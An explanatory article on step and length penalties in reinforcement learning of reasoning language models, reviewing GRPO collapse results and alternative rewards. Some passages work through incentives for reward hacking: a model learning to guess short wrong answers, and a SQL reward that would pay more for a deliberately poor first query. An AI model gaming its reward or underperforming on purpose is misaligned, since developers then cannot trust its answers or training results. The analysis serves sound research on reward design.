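A language model writes its answer as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each token is then a step, the whole answer is an episode, and a program that checks the final result gives the terminal reward. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which takes time and money, so many developers apply a step penalty by subtracting a little reward for every token. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a short failure can earn more reward than a long attempt.

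Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.3 for using 8,000 tokens. On a hard problem, it can reason for 8,000 tokens and succeed one time in five, or guess after 200 tokens with virtually no chance of being right.

reason: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

guess: 0 − 0.0075 = −0.0075

The model does better to guess. Reasoning pays only if its chance of success is above about 29%.

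A language model that stops reasoning early may still be right, unlike a robot that drops its crate. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut short a model's reasoning on problems that it had solved. The model still solved about three-quarters of them with half of its reasoning, and nearly half of them with a quarter of its reasoning. The full reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens, so stopping halfway saves about 1,200 tokens and loses about a quarter of the successes. The break-even penalty is therefore roughly 0.25/1,200, or 0.0002 per token, which is more than five times the penalty in the example. A penalty can thus be harmless on problems that a model usually solves but too high on problems that it usually fails. Because the same model handles both, a habit of guessing learned on hard problems may spread to easier ones.

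### How a tiny charge gets a large effect

Many developers train reasoning models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). This algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other, so it needs no learned estimate of the value of a state. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

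Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Here are four wrong answers to one question, with two different charges for using the full limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Length | Reward at a charge of 0.3 | Reward at a charge of 0.01 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.0375 | −0.00125 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.0750 | −0.00250 | 0.45 |
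| 3,000 | −0.1125 | −0.00375 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.1500 | −0.00500 | −1.34 |

The rewards for these answers differ only because of length, so the shortest answer gets the highest advantage. Making the penalty thirty times smaller also makes the standard deviation of the rewards thirty times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. However, code often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens the effect of very small penalties. Without a penalty on wrong answers, all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

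Suppose the 4,000-token answer is right and gets a reward of 1, while the three wrong ones still incur the smaller penalty. The gap between right and wrong then dominates the standard deviation, so the advantages of the three wrong answers differ by less than 0.01, compared with 1.8 in the all-wrong group.

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 2.8% of groups of 16. At a 5% success rate, that rises to 44%. When a reward penalizes right answers for length, easy problems also produce groups in which only length separates the answers, because all 16 are right. At a 95% success rate, this happens in 44% of groups.

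### Wrong answers and collapse

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame this normalisation for the collapse of some models under length penalties, in which length and accuracy both drop sharply. They overstate the effect when they say that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths of the wrong answers converge. Their formula always gives 1 or −1 in a group of two, and the advantage can't exceed 3.9 in a group of 16. The weight of each token does grow, so a difference of one token can count as much as a difference of a thousand.

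To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 1,200 model updates, with groups of 16 answers and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. A right answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. A wrong answer's reward also depended on its length, with a weight that varied between runs. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on the MATH-500 test and used 5,553 tokens per problem.

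| Weight on wrong answers | After 400 steps | After 800 steps | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, repeated from a different random start | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.4%, 1,005 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 62.8%, 832 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
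| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 82.8%, 1,812 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

All three runs with a weight above zero collapsed, even at 0.01, which is one-thirtieth of the bonus for right answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse almost certain, and that removing it is necessary but not enough to prevent collapse.

Five runs are too few to establish this. The zero-weight run that collapsed followed nearly the same course as the run at 0.01. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of its weight, all three runs with nonzero weights would still collapse one time in eight.

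Lee and colleagues also tried other rewards. They count collapses in all eight cases with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers, and in one of the six without. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method that also collapsed. But the formula they list for it gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, so it belongs with the rewards that penalize length only in right answers. Moving it would change the counts to seven of seven with such a penalty and two of seven without.

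They argue that a fixed deduction for exceeding a length threshold is safe because it gives no reason to shorten an answer already below it. Normalisation still magnifies the deduction when only some answers in a group exceed the threshold, but the pressure to shorten answers stops once none do.

### The sign of the charge

There is a more serious problem with the three weighted runs. The printed formula gives a wrong answer

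−weight × (1 − length/limit)

At a weight of 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets about −0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens about −0.015. This penalises short wrong answers more, so training on a group of wrong answers would push the model to write more. The analysis assumes the opposite, a penalty proportional to length, which would give the same two answers about −0.012 and −0.085.

The paper's list of exact formulas repeats the printed version, but the code may still do what the analysis describes. If the code follows the printed formula, the wrong answers can't have caused the collapses in the way Lee and colleagues explain. The brevity bonus for right answers would then be the more likely cause, because a run with only that bonus also collapsed. Until someone checks the code, the result at 0.01 is poor evidence that a tiny penalty on long wrong answers is dangerous.

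Their plain length penalty doesn't have this ambiguity. It subtracts 0.3 × length/limit from every answer, right or wrong, so it is an ordinary step penalty. After 400 steps, accuracy was 86.8% and answer length was 3,279 tokens. By the end of the run, they had fallen to 68.0% and 561 tokens. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 30% to zero. This is the clearest case here of a language model learning to give short, wrong answers under a step penalty, but it is a single run, and the penalty also applied to right answers.

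The collapse didn't improve the return even under that reward. The return, calculated from the average accuracy and length on MATH-500, was about 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 at the end. These figures are approximate because the model trained on other problems. Still, an earlier version of the model seems to have had a better policy than the final one, which suggests that the training algorithm contributed to the collapse as well as the reward. If so, lowering the penalty may not help much, because GRPO scales it up again whenever the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect.

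### A bonus that backs off

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward, or ACOER. Wrong answers incur no length charge, and the bonus for short right answers adjusts itself during training in two ways:

- **The length that counts as short** is 85% of the running average length of right answers, but never less than 512 tokens. A fixed limit would keep rewarding cuts in the same way however short the answers had become.
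- **The weight of the bonus** starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over 100 steps.

| Test | Before training | Reward for accuracy only | Fixed bonus, the run that didn't collapse | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 4,091 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 88.4%, 2,134 tokens |
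| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 tokens | 77.6%, 6,277 tokens | 70.9%, 4,149 tokens | 78.1%, 3,509 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens | 33.3%, 11,836 tokens | 10.0%, 8,191 tokens | 36.7%, 8,922 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 tokens | 56.2%, 7,982 tokens | 33.2%, 4,767 tokens | 55.3%, 5,177 tokens |

ACOER cut the tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. Training for accuracy alone cut them by 26%, so some of that reduction would have happened anyway. On the hardest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale, ACOER's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The run with the fixed bonus looks acceptable on MATH-500 but lost two-thirds of its successes on AIME, so a designer should test a length penalty on problems harder than the ones it is meant to shorten.

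The results come from one ACOER run. Training with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse in one run out of two, so this one success is weak evidence that the adjustments prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues say that the small gains in accuracy aren't statistically significant and that larger models may behave differently.

(Anyone who implements ACOER should check its bonus formula, which takes the logarithm of 6 − 5 × length/budget. That is undefined for a right answer more than about 2% longer than the running average, so the original code presumably clips it.)

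They also report that a high share of groups in which every answer had the same reward was a warning sign of collapse. This share passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell in the runs that collapsed, but stayed below 35% in the stable runs.

### Other ways to charge only right answers

Charging a language model for tokens or turns only when its answer is right is a success-only time charge. In games where the agent can always lose quickly, such a charge gives it no incentive to lose. Several research groups have tried versions of this charge on language models, and they disagree about what else should be added to it.

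Peng and colleagues argue that wrong answers distort the effect of a length penalty even when only right answers incur it. Suppose a group of eight answers includes two right ones, of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. A right answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer earns 0. The right answers then earn 0.85 and 0.75, which are 0.65 and 0.55 above the group mean of 0.2. Without the penalty, each would be 0.75 above the mean. Even the shorter right answer loses credit, because the mean includes six wrong answers that aren't penalized for length.

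In GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation restores nearly all of this. The two advantages are 1.87 and 1.58, compared with 1.73 each without the charge. The distortion matters more for algorithms that skip the division, including the leave-one-out method that Peng and colleagues use, which compares each answer with the average of the others.

The paper's own reward compares the length of a correct answer only with other correct answers. It multiplies the length penalty by the fraction of the group's answers that are correct, so a question the model solves one time in four gets a quarter of the full penalty. Keeping the penalty separate from the accuracy reward prevents it from growing to the same size when every answer is correct.

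Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use an answer's length as the sign of difficulty. A right answer earns 1 plus a bonus that shrinks with the square root of its length. They set the bonus coefficient to 4, so a 400-token answer gets an extra 0.2 and a 10,000-token answer an extra 0.04. Cutting the shorter answer by a third therefore adds five times as much reward as cutting the longer one by a third. They warn against standardising lengths within a group, because that makes the pressure to be brief as strong on long answers as on short ones. They also use a leave-one-out method. Moving their bonus into GRPO would bring the standardising back whenever every answer in a group was right, because GRPO standardises rewards and only the bonuses would differ.

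In *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025), the model reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words, and decides after each round whether to continue. The charge for rounds applies only to right answers and averages zero across them, so a group of answers can't raise its total reward by getting shorter. Ning and colleagues found that the model could still trade accuracy for brevity. This may be because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward, so centring the charge changes nothing when every answer in the group is right. Ning and colleagues therefore apply the charge only when every answer is right, and reward longer right answers when some are wrong.

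Their charge had a coefficient of just 0.0001, yet training roughly halved the reasoning. That is what normalisation would lead us to expect.

| Method and model | Test | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, plain length penalty, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 81.2%, 76.1% | 1,683, 421 |
| The same | AIME 2025 | 21.9%, 23.3% | 12,158, 10,160 |
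| Peng and colleagues, their own reward, same model | GSM8K | 81.2%, 85.0% | 1,683, 1,211 |
| The same | AIME 2025 | 21.9%, 26.5% | 12,158, 9,616 |
| Ling and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 76.5%, 86.3% | 720, 411 |
| Ling and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 92.6%, 90.1% | 1,629, 218 |
| The same | AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 55.7% | 12,816, 9,056 |
| Ning and colleagues, model first trained on a fixed length | GSM8K-Aug | 49.7%, 50.1% | 8, 3.8 |
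| Ning and colleagues, model first trained on varying lengths | GSM8K-Aug | 51.4%, 48.1% | 10.3, 3.9 |

The rows from different papers aren't directly comparable. Peng et al. and Ling et al. start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, one paper reports 81.2% accuracy and 1,683 tokens for that model, while the other reports 76.5% and 720.

Peng and colleagues say that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too weak on easy ones. But their plain length penalty, which they describe as applying only to right answers, reduced accuracy most on easy problems. With one model, accuracy fell 5.1 points on GSM8K and rose slightly on AIME 2025. With a second model, it fell 9.7 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on AIME. Groups in which every answer is right are most common on easy problems, so the magnified penalty in those groups is a plausible cause.

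On the other hand, scaling the penalty by the success rate did seem to help on hard problems. Without the scaling, the method scored 21.9% on AIME 2025 instead of 26.5%, while its score on an easier test stayed about the same. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to between one and two problems.

Ling and colleagues compare their fading bonus with an earlier method by Arora and Zanette that does standardise lengths. With the larger model, both methods cut GSM8K answers to a little over 200 tokens with similar accuracy, but on AIME 2024 Arora and Zanette's method scored 48.7% and the fading bonus 55.7%. These results are more reliable than most of the comparisons here because they average three training runs for each setting.

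A length reward can also fail because the model rarely produces short answers to learn from. Han and colleagues sampled 500 answers to one problem and found hardly any under 1,000 tokens. They therefore cut some of the model's reasoning short during training, made it answer immediately, and gave the shortest correct answer in each group the largest bonus. This gave the model examples of stopping early and being right, which a length penalty alone can't provide. On a set of Olympiad problems, accuracy rose by 4.6% and length fell by 46.3%.

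### Charging agents for turns

A language model acting as an agent works over many turns, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A designer can penalize each turn or tool call instead of each token.

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. During training the model gets up to four attempts, and after each failure a program compares its query with the correct one and lists the errors. The reward for a correct query is 2 on the first turn and halves with each further turn, to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A run that never succeeds gets nothing for accuracy, and the model can't end a run early by failing, so it has no incentive to fail quickly.

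Without the halving, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 47.5% on the development set of BIRD, a difficult collection of database questions, and from 87.1% to 61.3% on the development set of Spider, another such collection. The untrained model scored higher on both, with 52.3% and 79.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model came to rely on the feedback to repair its queries, so its first attempts got worse. The tests allowed only one turn and gave no feedback, so the penalty for turns helped by keeping the training close to test conditions.

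The other reward terms can outweigh the halving. The model also earns up to 1 for improving between its first and last query, and loses 0.25 for not improving. It gets 0.5 for correct formatting and another 0.5 if its first and last queries both run. Under the printed formulas, a correct first query therefore earns 2.75, while a poor query that runs, followed by a correct one, can earn up to 3. The model can therefore earn more by starting with a poor query, unless the code makes an exception for success on the first turn.

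Another option is to penalise only turns that achieve nothing. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise an agent when an observation exactly repeats an earlier one from the same episode. One of their tests is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks within 50 steps. Every impossible action in ALFWorld returns the same message, so the agent is penalised for each one after the first.

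The penalty is 1/40 of the reward for success. If it applied at every step, it would add up to 1.25 times the success reward over 50 steps. The rule does not penalize a long search that keeps finding new things.

Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 training steps with identical settings apart from the penalty. On familiar scenes, the agent with the penalty succeeded in 57.8% of episodes and the one without it in 39.1%. On new scenes, the figures were 52.3% and 34.4%. The share of steps with repeated observations fell from 59.3% to 37.0% on familiar scenes. Each agent was trained only once. Training became unstable when the penalty was 1/10 of the success reward, and a penalty of 1/100 had no visible benefit.

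The rule suits a game in which repetition is nearly always a waste. It would also penalize a programming agent for sensible behaviour, such as rerunning a test to confirm a result. If the task allowed quitting, an agent that was stuck and expected many more repeats could gain by doing so.

Neither of these papers tests whether charging for each turn or tool call makes an agent answer too early when it can answer at any time. The arithmetic suggests this is worth testing. Suppose a research agent has made two searches and has a 30% chance of being right if it answers now. Three more searches would raise that chance to 60%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

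| Rule | Further searches pay if each search costs less than |
|---|---|
| Every search costs something | 0.10 |
| Searches cost something only if the answer is right | 0.125 |
| Every search costs something, and a wrong answer also loses 1 | 0.20 |
| Searches cost something only if the answer is right, and a wrong answer also loses 1 | 0.25 |

Charging for tokens and turns only when the answer is right helps much less than it did in the games, because an early answer is sometimes right and then incurs a smaller charge. Penalizing wrong answers helps more. A designer can test whether a trained agent stops too soon by making it continue for a few more searches after it submits an answer and measuring how often the answer improves.
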